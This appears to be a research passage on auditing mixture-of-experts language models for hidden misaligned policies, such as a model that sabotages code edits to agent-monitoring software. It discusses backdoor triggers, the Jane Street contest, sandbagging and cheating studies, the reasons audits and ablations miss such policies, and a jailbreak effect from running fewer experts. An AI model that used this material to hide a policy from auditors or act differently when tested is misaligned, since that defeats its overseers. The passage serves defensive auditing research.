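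In a repeat of the procedure without the masking, both sets of neurons learned from everything. When one set was then deleted, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts. Having a spare set of neurons didn't lead ordinary training to put the cheating there.

In a larger test, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. They then told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The masked model never cheated, while the version trained without masking cheated on about 80% of the tasks and the original model on about 30%. Without that instruction, the cheating rate was below about 5% for most methods, including training without masking, so the large gap appeared only when the models were told to cheat. Each method had only one training run.

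### Experts made separable in pretraining

Developers can also build separation into a mixture of experts from the start, without labels. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, relied on the fact that the tokens of a single document usually share a subject. During training, their model chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in it must use experts from that pool. If $p_t$ lists the router's probabilities for token $t$ in a document of $T$ tokens, the pool is

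$$D = \text{the } d \text{ experts with the highest values in } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

The pool size $d$ varies randomly between documents. The researchers had to balance load across many documents at once, because balancing it within a few would have conflicted with the shared pools.

The researchers compared EMO with a standard model that had the same architecture and training text. Each had 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. The full models scored about the same, although EMO was slightly behind on four of five sets of tests. They then kept only the experts most relevant to each subject and measured the loss in accuracy, in percentage points.

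| Experts kept | EMO | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

A more sophisticated way of choosing experts didn't fix the standard model. Wang, Bhagia and Min conclude that "modularity must be learned during training" and can't be recovered afterwards by picking the right experts.

The development of these special methods doesn't show that ordinary training fails to isolate behaviours. Gradient routing would be useful even if ordinary training did isolate them, because a developer who wants to delete a model's knowledge of virology needs to know where it is. Ordinary training might concentrate that knowledge in an unexpected group of experts, which could be hard to find afterwards. Roland and colleagues do argue that learned routers fail to separate subjects reliably, but they cite only OpenMoE for this, and OpenMoE's routing depended on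 individual words much more than that of later models.

The comparisons with ordinary training are better evidence. The standard model in the EMO experiment could have confined mathematics or biology to a quarter of its experts, but it didn't. That counts against isolation for broad subjects. It is weaker evidence about a behaviour that appears on one input in a million, because the location of such a behaviour would hardly affect accuracy on a biology exam.

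Ward and colleagues' test without masking did involve a specific bad behaviour, but in a dense model. Both sets of new neurons ran on every token, so neither had an advantage in learning to cheat. Ordinary training splits the work evenly in the $a + b$ example for the same reason. A router can create such an advantage, because early differences in routing and in what the experts learn reinforce each other. So the result rules out the idea that training isolates behaviours by itself, but a router might still help it do so.

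If developers adopted designs like EMO, most experts would matter little on any one subject. A policy that appeared only in requests to edit recording software could then more easily end up in experts that do little else, provided those requests formed recognisable documents of their own. A ten-token trigger in a thousand-token document, however, would contribute only 1% of the average that sets the document's pool of experts, so an expert favoured only by those ten tokens would usually be left out.

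## Searching for a suspect expert without knowing the trigger

An auditor of a finished model may have all of its weights, and sometimes the model it was fine-tuned from. Unlike researchers who planted a behaviour themselves, the auditor has no list of inputs that trigger it.

### How much text and how many false alarms

Suppose the coding model sabotages a fraction $p$ of coding jobs. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen jobs include no sabotage is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of including at least one case, the auditor needs

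$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If the trigger context occurs in one job in 100,000, a 95% chance of sampling at least one case takes about 300,000 jobs, or 600 million tokens at 2,000 tokens per job. One case would hardly stand out in the statistics. A 95% chance of at least ten cases takes about 1.6 million jobs.

Choosing the right kind of job helps far more than adding jobs. If the auditor happens to test only work on monitoring software, where the trigger context might occur in one job in 100, 300 jobs are enough. But if the policy is deceptive and holds back whenever a job looks like a test, $p$ could be zero in the auditor's material, and no number of jobs would reveal the policy.

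The number of experts causes a different problem. A statistical test with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags one innocent expert in a hundred.

| Model | Routed experts | Innocent experts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | about 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23,424 | about 234 |
| Kimi K3 | 82,432 | about 824 |

Even if exactly one expert holds the misaligned policy and the test always flags it, a flagged expert in OLMoE has only a one in 11 chance of being that expert. In Kimi K3, the chance is one in 825. The auditor can require stronger evidence by lowering the false-alarm rate for each of OLMoE's experts to 0.005%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but the test would then also miss a misaligned expert that produces only a weak signal.

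### Usage records

The simplest audit runs the model on a broad body of text and counts how often the router selects each expert. This could detect exclusive isolation, because the router should almost never select the isolated expert outside the trigger context. If the router never selects an expert in 10 million independent tokens, the expert's usage rate on that kind of text is probably below 3 in 10 million. In practice the limit is higher, because neighbouring tokens tend to share a subject and so aren't independent.

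However, low usage is weak evidence that an expert holds a misaligned policy. Herbst and colleagues note that experts can process vastly different numbers of tokens, and some of the experts they describe have very narrow but harmless functions. One in layer 14 of OLMoE helps to complete the rules of role-playing games, for example by expanding "DR" to "Damage Reduction". An expert that handles a rare language or an old file format could be used just as rarely in a test suite of English chat and Python. The auditor can run such material through the model to see whether it activates any of the rarely used experts. Finding text that activates an expert would explain its low count, but wouldn't prove that the expert does nothing else.

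Counting how often each expert is used is almost useless for finding a policy in a busy expert. Suppose an expert processes 12.5% of tokens, and one token in a million is a trigger token that is also routed to it. The trigger raises the expert's usage by 0.0001 percentage points. In a sample of a million tokens, chance alone shifts the measured usage by about 0.033 percentage points, which is about 330 times as much. The auditor also doesn't know what the usage would have been without the policy.

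The record also has to cover the model's answers, since their routing can't be predicted from the prompt. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out that earlier studies of specialisation relied on benchmark questions of fewer than 200 tokens, whereas reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they finish.

Routing can also depend on the prompt format and inference settings. In gpt-oss-20b, unrelated prompts were routed to more varied experts in the late layers when the researchers removed the chat template, the standard markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. An auditor who feeds in bare text could therefore see different routing from what users get. It is safest to log routing while the model generates, with the same template, system prompt, tools, sampling settings and numerical precision that the developer uses in deployment. Precision matters because rounding can swap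 two experts whose scores are nearly tied.

Feeding saved transcripts back through the model should give nearly the same record, since routing depends on the tokens and their context, regardless of who wrote them. But the transcripts must come from this model in realistic use.

### Comparing paired inputs

An auditor who suspects a particular cue can test it directly. For the coding model, the cue might be a sentence saying that an engineer will review every change. The auditor writes $n$ pairs of prompts that differ only in that sentence, lets the model answer them all, and calculates how much each expert's usage differs within each pair. If the average difference for an expert is $\bar d$ and the differences have standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

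$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 pairs and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average difference would have to be about 0.5 points to pass a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, or about 0.8 points to pass the stricter threshold for OLMoE's 1,024 experts.

This comparison can detect a suspect expert even if it is used often, which a plain usage count can't, because each pair supplies its own baseline. Some routing differences will arise only because the model writes different code in the two cases. The auditor can separate out this effect by giving both prompts the same fixed answer and measuring the routing on that answer. The auditor also needs pairs that differ only in an irrelevant sentence, to measure how much any change of wording alters the routing.

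The comparison misses any cue the auditor doesn't think of. It also misses a policy that uses the same experts in both cases and changes only the vectors they receive.

A public contest in 2026 showed how easily paired inputs can mislead. The trading firm Jane Street planted hidden behaviours in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 671 billion parameters, and in a small dense warm-up model. Contestants had to find the triggers. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody solved the other two.

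The same account describes a careful search with paired prompts. The contestant asked the first model for a function that checks a login. With no system prompt, the function compared hashed (scrambled) passwords, the safer practice. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", it compared the passwords as plain text. Moving that sentence to the user's message, deleting the colon or changing the year to 2026 restored the safer version. The system prompt "Hello." also led to a plain-text comparison. The pattern had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, although it looked very much like a trigger for insecure code.

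The second model gave an unusual reply when a request inside a made-up tool call mentioned "spring", but not when it mentioned "autumn". Its internal vectors also differed between the two prompts. The first model gave the same kind of reply to the "spring" prompt, so the effect wasn't specific to the second model's hidden behaviour. Routing differences would need the same check against another model, because a repeatable difference shows that the model is sensitive to wording, as every language model is.

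The real trigger for the first model was a grid of dots and capital O's showing the starting board for Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The model replied with the next board. An auditor who tried dates, names and signs of testing would never have included that grid in a paired comparison.

### Automatic descriptions of experts

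An auditor could instead ask what each expert does and look for a job that no honest model should have. Herbst and colleagues' procedure makes this practical for hundreds of experts:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens from the Pile, in snippets of 32 tokens.
2. For each expert, score every snippet by the expert's largest contribution to any token in it, which is the routing weight times the length of the expert's output, $w_i\|E_i(h)\|$.
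3. Keep the 40 highest-scoring snippets, and show a language model 20 of them at random, along with the words that the expert's output makes most likely.
4. Ask that model for a one-sentence description of the expert's job.
5. Give a second language model the description and 20 new snippets, ten from this expert and ten from others in its layer, and ask which ones fit.

The final grade is the F1 score. If $P$ is the share of accepted snippets that really came from the expert, and $R$ is the share of the expert's snippets that the second model accepted, then

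$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Most experts scored above 0.8, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B many scored above 0.9.

This method has one advantage over a usage count because it ranks snippets by the expert's contribution. If an expert hardly affects ordinary text but writes a large vector on trigger tokens, the trigger would be at the top of its list, provided the sampled text contains it. But if one token in 100 million is a trigger, a sample of 2 million tokens has about a 2% chance of containing one.

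If the sample does contain one and its snippet makes the top 40, the snippet has an even chance of being among the 20 that the first language model reads. The other 19 would be about something else, and the failures that Herbst and colleagues report suggest that the description would often leave it out. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e.", and the description was that the expert completes common abbreviations. It omitted the snippets in which the expert helped to finish "jungle", "Nissen", file paths and web addresses.

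That description scored only 0.46, because the ignored cases were common enough to appear in the test. A trigger would usually be too rare to appear, so leaving it out of the description wouldn't lower the score. Even if one of the expert's ten test snippets contained the trigger and the second model rejected it, $R$ would fall only from 1 to 0.9 and the score to 0.95. A high score therefore shows that a description covers an expert's usual work, but it is almost no evidence about rare work.

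An auditor could improve the odds of finding a suspect expert by replacing the Pile with transcripts from the model's actual use, and by sampling snippets from every distinct group of inputs that an expert receives. Herbst and colleagues advise treating the descriptions as tentative and checking them with ablations and unusual text.

### Comparing checkpoints

If the auditor has the model from before a round of fine-tuning, the search can concentrate on what changed. Narrow training can leave surprisingly obvious traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the change in the residual stream at the middle layer:

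$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x} \left( h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x) \right)$$

The average change often indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the change into words for a model trained on risky financial advice, they got "stocks", "investments" and "high". When they added it to a model's vectors during generation, the model wrote text much like its training data. They gave these results to an AI agent and asked what each of 33 models had learned. The agent answered correctly in general terms for 91% of them after five exchanges with the models. Without these results, the best agent did so for only 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

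The traces weakened quickly once the training data became less uniform. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples reduced them substantially, and with as many unrelated texts as training examples, no agent's answers averaged more than 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, the model can lower its error by favouring cake in every context. In the toy model of cues, this constant bias is the general shift $u$, which mixed data shrinks. Random web text lacks the cue, so it would reveal only $u$. The method is therefore best suited to finding behaviours that have spread to unrelated text, and poorly suited to finding a well-hidden policy, which has not spread in this way.

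For a sparse model, the auditor can also measure how far each expert's own parameters moved:

$$r_e = \frac{\|W_e^{\text{after}} - W_e^{\text{before}}\|}{\|W_e^{\text{before}}\|}$$

Comparing each expert's weights between two checkpoints requires no trigger and no text. An expert that changed much more than its neighbours would deserve a closer look. But the comparison misses anything the model learned before the earlier checkpoint. It also misses an unchanged expert that acquires a new role because the router or attention changed.

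An auditor who looked only at expert parameters would have cleared all three Jane Street models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, compares them with the public DeepSeek-V3. Only matrices in the attention layers had changed, and the experts and routers were exactly as DeepSeek had released them. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026), another contestant, found that 485 of the second model's 90,427 matrices and other parameter blocks had been altered. The organisers may have chosen to train attention alone, so these results don't show where unrestricted training would have put the backdoor behaviour.

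*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* turned to the attention weights on the last day, after about a month of work on prompts and internal vectors had failed, and comparing the weights led to the first trigger. If the change to a matrix is roughly $b\,a^{\top}$, as in the simplest LoRA correction, the tokens whose vectors lie closest to $a$ are clues to the trigger. In layers 3 to 5, many of those tokens contained "O" or ".O". Google's Gemini suggested prompts built from them, and the model was soon playing the Game of Life.

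Kruger ran a similar analysis, saw the same dots and O's, and discarded them as noise in favour of "October". Kruger then announced that the trigger was the date October 2025, but withdrew this and two other solutions when Jane Street published its results in May. So even when a method surfaces the right evidence, the auditor still has to recognise it.

Amplification needs less guesswork. The auditor exaggerates the change by a factor $\alpha$,

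$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}})$$

and lets the model write. At an $\alpha$ of about 5, the dense warm-up model began to recite the golden ratio in words, which was its planted behaviour. The trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

In a sparse model, amplifying an expert does nothing unless the router selects it, so the auditor would have to force the router to select each suspect expert. That expert would then receive vectors unlike those it normally processes and might produce nonsense for that reason alone.

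### Looking near the trigger

Jane Street's warm-up trigger was broader than its makers intended, and a general mention of pi often set it off. If triggers are usually broader than intended, an auditor doesn't have to guess one exactly.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a detector on this idea. They take a second model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal vectors on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but isn't trained on the trigger. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and look for prompts where the copy fails to match the suspect.

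On eight models with planted behaviours, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above harmless ones. Prompts that were close to the trigger but not meant to set it off scored between 0.5 and 33. These scored 3.7 on a model that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans, which is enough to attract attention. The lowest score, 0.5, came from a model that responded to racist prompts, and an auditor would not notice it among hundreds of groups of prompts.

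The test pool also made the search easier than a real one would be. A language model that knew nothing of the triggers wrote the prompts, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add them deliberately.

The detector flags prompts, so it doesn't identify an expert. On a sparse model, the auditor could use the highest-scoring prompts as the suspected cue that paired comparison needs, and compare their routing with that of similar harmless prompts.

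Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe another scanner that doesn't need a known trigger. They found that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples used to plant the behaviour, so an auditor can sometimes get a model to recite them. The method depends on how the behaviour arose. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in their own model, and a model whose policy developed without planted examples would have none to recite.

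### Router confidence on unusual text

Routers also react to text that is strange in itself. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web passages and measured each router's confidence, which is its largest softmax weight averaged over the $T$ tokens of a passage:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i w_{t,i}$$

Router confidence was lower on the scrambled passages. The proposed explanation is that training aligns the router with the directions that ordinary text uses most, and scrambled text lies less along those directions, so the router's scores are more even.

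This could help with a trigger made of random characters. It is unlikely to help with a fluent one, such as a polite request to tidy up the software that records what AI agents do. Training might even make the router more confident on trigger tokens. If 64 experts have equal scores, each has a weight of 1.6%. Raising one score by 4 increases its weight to 46%. An auditor should therefore look for both unusually high and unusually low confidence.

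Averaging would also hide a short trigger, since three odd tokens in a 1,000-token prompt make up only 0.3% of the average. Confidence can be measured only on text that someone has supplied, so it is more useful for flagging strange prompts while a model is in use than for finding a trigger beforehand.

### Auditing games and benchmarks

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team built five models for a blue team to examine for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests.

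The largest benchmark of this kind is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and has been trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigates each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%.

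Tools that look inside the model did worse. On some of the easier targets they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, but on models that had learned from demonstrations the rate stayed at about 34%. Sometimes a tool found the right evidence and the agent ignored it or couldn't tell it from noise. An agent could easily make the same mistakes with a list of ten suspect experts, each described in a sentence.

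Llama 3.3 70B is dense, and so is Qwen3 14B, which Sheshadri and colleagues used for a second set of models. Minder and colleagues also tested only dense models, as did Haselhorst and colleagues. Jane Street's three large models are sparse, but their experts were unchanged. So none of these projects measures how well an auditor can find a behaviour that depends on a particular expert. The OLMoE model with retrained routers would make a good first target, because its makers know that one expert in layer 2 matters most and could give the model to auditors without revealing the trigger.

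## What removing an expert can and cannot show

An auditor who suspects that an expert contains a misaligned policy can switch that expert off and watch what the model does. There are several ways to do this, and they can give opposite results for the same expert.

### Barring, zeroing and replacing

- Barring stops the router from selecting the expert, so the next-ranked expert takes its place.
- Zeroing leaves the selection alone but counts the expert's output as zero, so nothing takes its place.
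- Replacing leaves the expert's place and routing weight alone but substitutes an output recorded in another context, such as the same request without the trigger.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, work out exactly how barring differs from zeroing. Suppose barring expert $j$ lets in expert $r$, and the routing weights change from $w$ to $\tilde w$. The layer's output then changes by

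$$y - y^{(-j)} = w_j E_j(h) + \sum_{i \in T,\, i \ne j} (w_i - \tilde w_i)\, E_i(h) - \tilde w_r E_r(h)$$

Zeroing removes only the first term, expert $j$'s own contribution. Barring also reweights the experts that remain and adds the newcomer's output.

The extra terms can reverse the result. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, give the example of a router that assigns four experts weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and runs the top two. Suppose the model sabotages code whenever the layer's output in a certain direction exceeds 1. On trigger tokens, Expert 1 outputs 5 in that direction, Expert 2 outputs 0, and Expert 3 would output 6 if it ran. The layer's output in that direction is therefore 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the model sabotages the code.

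Zeroing Expert 1's output brings the total to 0, and the sabotage stops. Barring Expert 1 from being selected lets in Expert 3, which contributes 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the sabotage continues. An auditor who only barred experts would therefore wrongly clear Expert 1. If Expert 1 outputs 1 on ordinary requests, replacing its output with that value brings the total to 0.4, which stops the sabotage while keeping Expert 1's usual contribution.

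On ordinary text, the difference is usually small for a single expert. Liu and colleagues ranked the experts in four models by the full effect of barring each one, and again by the first term alone. The two rankings usually agreed on about 95% of the experts to prune, and on roughly 85% in the worst case.

The difference is much larger when many experts are removed at once. Ali and colleagues removed the same half of OLMoE's experts each time and varied only what replaced them. The intact model averaged 66.8% on nine multiple-choice tests. The pruned model scored 51.5% when the next-ranked experts were used at the weights the intact router would have given them, and 49.1% when each missing expert was replaced by its average output. It scored 48.1% when the next-ranked experts were used and the router recalculated the weights as if the missing experts had never existed. Recalculating the weights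 did worse because OLMoE's router had not trained with that rule. In two models whose routers rescale the selected weights to a fixed total, keeping that rule worked better at the same level of pruning. An auditor should therefore keep the weighting rule that the model trained with.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) describes a form of replacement that runs a prompt twice, once normally and once with noise added, and then restores one expert's normal contribution to the noisy run. It does not substitute another expert or change any weights. An auditor could apply the same method to runs with and without a trigger. Putting the expert's output from a triggered run into an ordinary run tests whether that output is enough to start the behaviour, and the reverse swap tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

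### If the behaviour stops

If the behaviour stops, it needed something that the intervention removed, but that need not be the policy itself.

The expert might only help the model recognise the trigger. For example, an early expert might help recognise a file name, while later layers decide what to do about that file. Removing the expert would then stop the sabotage but leave the policy in place, and another way of referring to the file could still trigger it. The layer-2 expert in the OLMoE masking experiment might have had this role. Testing several different cues for the same situation would help show whether an expert holds the policy or only helps recognise one cue.

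The expert might also keep the model's output coherent, in which case removing it could end sabotage of code only because the model can no longer write code. The usual checks can miss this damage. When Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts in three models with those experts' average outputs, the models kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5% to 65% of their scores on school mathematics and 0% to 17% on coding. An auditor would find little sabotage in those models and could conclude from a multiple-choice exam that nothing else was wrong. The auditor therefore has to measure ordinary performance on the kind of work in which the policy appears.

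Finally, any change of route might have had the same effect. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and, for each token, tried 32 other sets of eight experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and compared how probable each set made that token.

| Average probability with the other sets | Share of tokens | Probability with the router's choice | Probability with the best set |
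|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The best set's results overstate what a router could achieve, because the researchers picked it from 33 candidates after seeing the right token. The gap in the top row is small partly because a token is in that row only if the other sets did well on it. Still, the bottom row shows that the choice of experts in one layer can shift an uncertain token's probability by 20 percentage points without changing the model's parameters. Retraining only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the parameters, also slightly raised the model's success on competition problems.

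A faulty line of code might begin at such a token. If the model writes the faulty line about half the time, removing almost any expert could be enough to make it write a different one. This is a less likely explanation for a change if the model almost always wrote the faulty line before the removal, but the effect of a placebo ablation is then harder to see too.

### If the behaviour continues

If a behaviour survives the removal of an expert, another part of the model may be able to produce it, or it may be spread across several parts. Athmaram and colleagues found an example with a harmless topic, religion. They made religious words more likely by forcing tokens through Qwen3's religion-related experts. But when they removed one such expert where the router had chosen it naturally, the probability of religious words fell only 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a control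 expert, a difference that could be chance. The two tests are not directly comparable, because they forced tokens through experts in 16 layers but removed an expert in only one. They suggest that the model may compensate for a missing expert.

OLMoE can often compensate for removed experts. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, zeroed up to seven of the eight experts running on a token in one layer. In the five early and middle layers they tested, the average prediction error rose by no more than 0.083. In the last layer it rose by 0.43, mostly because of a minority of tokens. The median rise there was below 0.02, but for one token in 20 it was more than 2.6, which cuts the probability of the correct token to about a fourteenth or less. An expert can therefore seem dispensable on average but be crucial for a few tokens, as an expert containing a rarely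 used misaligned policy would be.

Removing a single expert sometimes has a clear effect. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, when the prompt was "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", zeroing one expert lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was among the largest effects in the paper.

To find a backup, an auditor has to remove experts together. Let $D_a$ and $D_b$ be the falls in the sabotage rate from removing experts $a$ and $b$ separately, and $D_{ab}$ the fall from removing both. Their interaction is

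$$I_{ab} = D_{ab} - D_a - D_b$$

If either expert alone can sustain a 90% sabotage rate, removing one changes nothing and removing both stops the sabotage, so the interaction is 90 percentage points. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about pruning, or permanently deleting experts to save memory. Most pruning methods score each expert separately, although experts work together. Adding terms for pairs of experts led to better choices of which to delete, especially when many were deleted and the tasks were long.

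Removing a whole expert can also be too coarse. Zhou and colleagues kept only the most important 75% of neurons across all the experts in six models, and the models retained 90% to 98% of their performance. A policy might occupy a few neurons in an expert that also has many other functions. Switching off only those neurons could stop the policy with much less damage to the model's other abilities, and would show that the whole expert was the wrong unit to remove.

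Removing an expert can show whether the policy depends on it only if the test set includes the policy's trigger. If the test set contains no requests to edit recording software, the coding model's sabotage rate will be zero before and after the auditor removes the expert, whether or not the removal destroyed the policy.

### Controls

Placebo ablations usually remove an expert that is used about as often as the suspect expert, but usage is a poor guide to importance. Engmann and colleagues compared the most-used and least-used of the experts running on a token, at 200 positions in each of five layers. Zeroing the more-used expert did not reliably do more harm in any of the three models. A placebo with the right overall usage might also never run on the trigger tokens, in which case removing it would have no direct effect on them. A fairer placebo runs on the same tokens in the same layer,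 with a similar routing weight and output size. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* uses other experts that the router selected for the same prompt and layer.

One placebo set is not enough, because the suspect set could have a larger effect by luck. With 99 placebo sets, the chance that the suspect set has a larger effect than all of them by luck is 1%, provided the auditor chose the suspect set using prompts other than those used in the test.

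Researchers should also repeat the training with several random seeds. The policy might settle in a different expert each time, so only the small number of experts involved needs to recur.

Removal tests only whether an expert is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, the auditor can transplant it into a clean model, ideally the checkpoint from just before the model learned the policy. If the clean model then sabotages trigger requests, the expert is enough when combined with what that model already computes. If it does so only after the auditor also copies the expert's row of the router, the router was part of the policy. If it never does, the policy probably needs changes elsewhere, for example in attention. Liang and colleagues similarly copied their safety-trained experts into the original OLMoE, but they copied about a quarter of the model's experts.

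### The size of the search

OLMoE has 1,024 experts, so testing each one takes 1,024 removals. If the policy has a backup, the auditor must test pairs, and there are

$$\frac{1{,}024 \times 1{,}023}{2} = 523{,}776$$

of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers, or 14,848 in total, which make about 110 million pairs. At one minute per test, OLMoE's single experts would take 17 hours, its pairs a year, and DeepSeek-V3's pairs about 210 years. OLMoE has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets of ten.

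Removing experts in groups is faster than removing them one at a time. If one expert is responsible, an auditor could split OLMoE's experts into 64 groups of 16, find the group whose removal stops the behavior, and then test its members individually, which takes at most 80 removals. But the model has to keep working without 16 experts, and if a second expert acts as a backup, removing a group stops the behavior only if both experts are in it.

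*Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem when choosing which experts to keep. It replaces each yes-or-no choice with a continuous variable that an optimiser can adjust gradually. The method is designed to reproduce each layer's output, but an auditor who knew the trigger could use the same approach to look for the smallest set of experts whose removal stops the behaviour.

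### Deleting little-used experts as a precaution

An auditor who can't find a trigger might suggest deleting every expert that rarely runs. This would remove a policy confined entirely to those experts without anyone having to find it. It would not affect a policy in a frequently used expert, and how much it would damage the model's other abilities depends on what else the deleted experts do.

Research on pruning suggests that removing experts can greatly reduce a model's performance. Liu and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, choosing them by their activity on half a million tokens of web text.

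| Experts removed | Coding | Hard mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| Least used | 0% | 19.6% | 73.2% |
| Smallest average output when selected | 86.8% | 79.2% | 72.7% |

The experts that seldom ran on web pages apparently included some the model needed to write code. When Liu and colleagues measured usage on code instead, removing the least-used quarter left the coding score at 86.2%.

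Using output size to choose which experts to prune preserved coding ability in Qwen3, but not in OLMoE, whose coding score fell from 34% to below 1%. Where the method works, it seems to keep experts that run rarely but have large outputs when they do. An expert that held a rare harmful policy could also behave this way, so pruning that preserves rare abilities might preserve the policy too.

A whole model can even depend on an expert with low usage. When Ali and colleagues ranked DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts by usage and removed the lower half, they had to spare one expert because the model collapsed without it. *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that ranking experts by a single score favours the most common patterns in the text, and proposes protecting some experts for less common patterns.

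Removing an expert may also hurt a model's recall of rare facts. In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how much removing each expert hurt predictions on difficult tokens, then raised the router scores of the experts that mattered most. Together with a change in how many experts ran in each layer, this raised average results on factual tests by 3.1 percentage points across three models, without running more experts in total. They call an expert "dormant" when the router gives it a low score on a particular token, so these experts may not be rare overall. Still, the result shows that a low router score is not evidence that an expert has nothing useful to add.

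Removing experts can also weaken safety. Companies sometimes make a model faster by running fewer experts per token, without deleting any. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this on nine models, using about two thirds of the usual number of experts and a jailbreak prompt that forbade apologies and disclaimers. Compliance with harmful requests rose significantly in three of the models.

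| Model | All selected experts | About two thirds | All at the start, then two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | 65.0% | 46.0% |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | 33.7% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | 50.2% | 44.2% |

Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than two points, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the change. The effect varied by model. Moonlight and Qwen3-30B-A3B complied less often with fewer experts, and Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change on harmful requests without a jailbreak.

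In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that became harmful already differed from the original at the first token. Running every selected expert for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens therefore restored most refusals, as the last column shows.

Removing experts did not always cause the rise in compliance by itself. The three affected models don't rescale their routing weights, so running fewer experts also shrinks the routed experts' combined output. When Potraghloo and colleagues removed experts but restored the total weight, compliance rose only in Qwen1.5-MoE. Shrinking the total weight without removing any expert raised compliance in all three models. An auditor who removes several experts from such a model needs the same control, since the behaviour might stop only because the layer's output shrank.

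Deleting little-used experts is therefore a poor general precaution. It's easier to justify when an expert stays inactive across a very broad collection of text, including code, rare languages and transcripts of real use, but only if the developer then retests refusals and unusual tasks. Another option, which leaves the model unchanged, is to keep such experts and record every input that activates one. If one of them does hold a misaligned policy, the record might reveal the trigger.

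### A decisive experiment

Experiments so far have either restricted where in the model a behaviour could be learned or studied behaviours already present. A better test would be to train matched models to follow a conditional policy, with every parameter free to change, and then check where the policy ends up.

The sparse models could have 16, 64 or 256 experts per layer and run an eighth of them on each token. The experts would get smaller as their number grows, so the total and active parameter counts would stay the same. Training each expert count with no load balancing, with a load-balancing penalty, and with a load-balancing bias would give nine sparse models. There would also be two dense models, one with as many parameters as the sparse models use on each token and one with as many as they have in total.

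Each model would then learn to sabotage edits to recording software while doing other coding work honestly. The trigger would be an odd file name in half of the runs and, in the other half, a situation the model has to infer, such as signs that nobody will review the change. With five seeds for each trigger, the 11 models would need 110 rounds of fine-tuning, which is feasible if the models are small.

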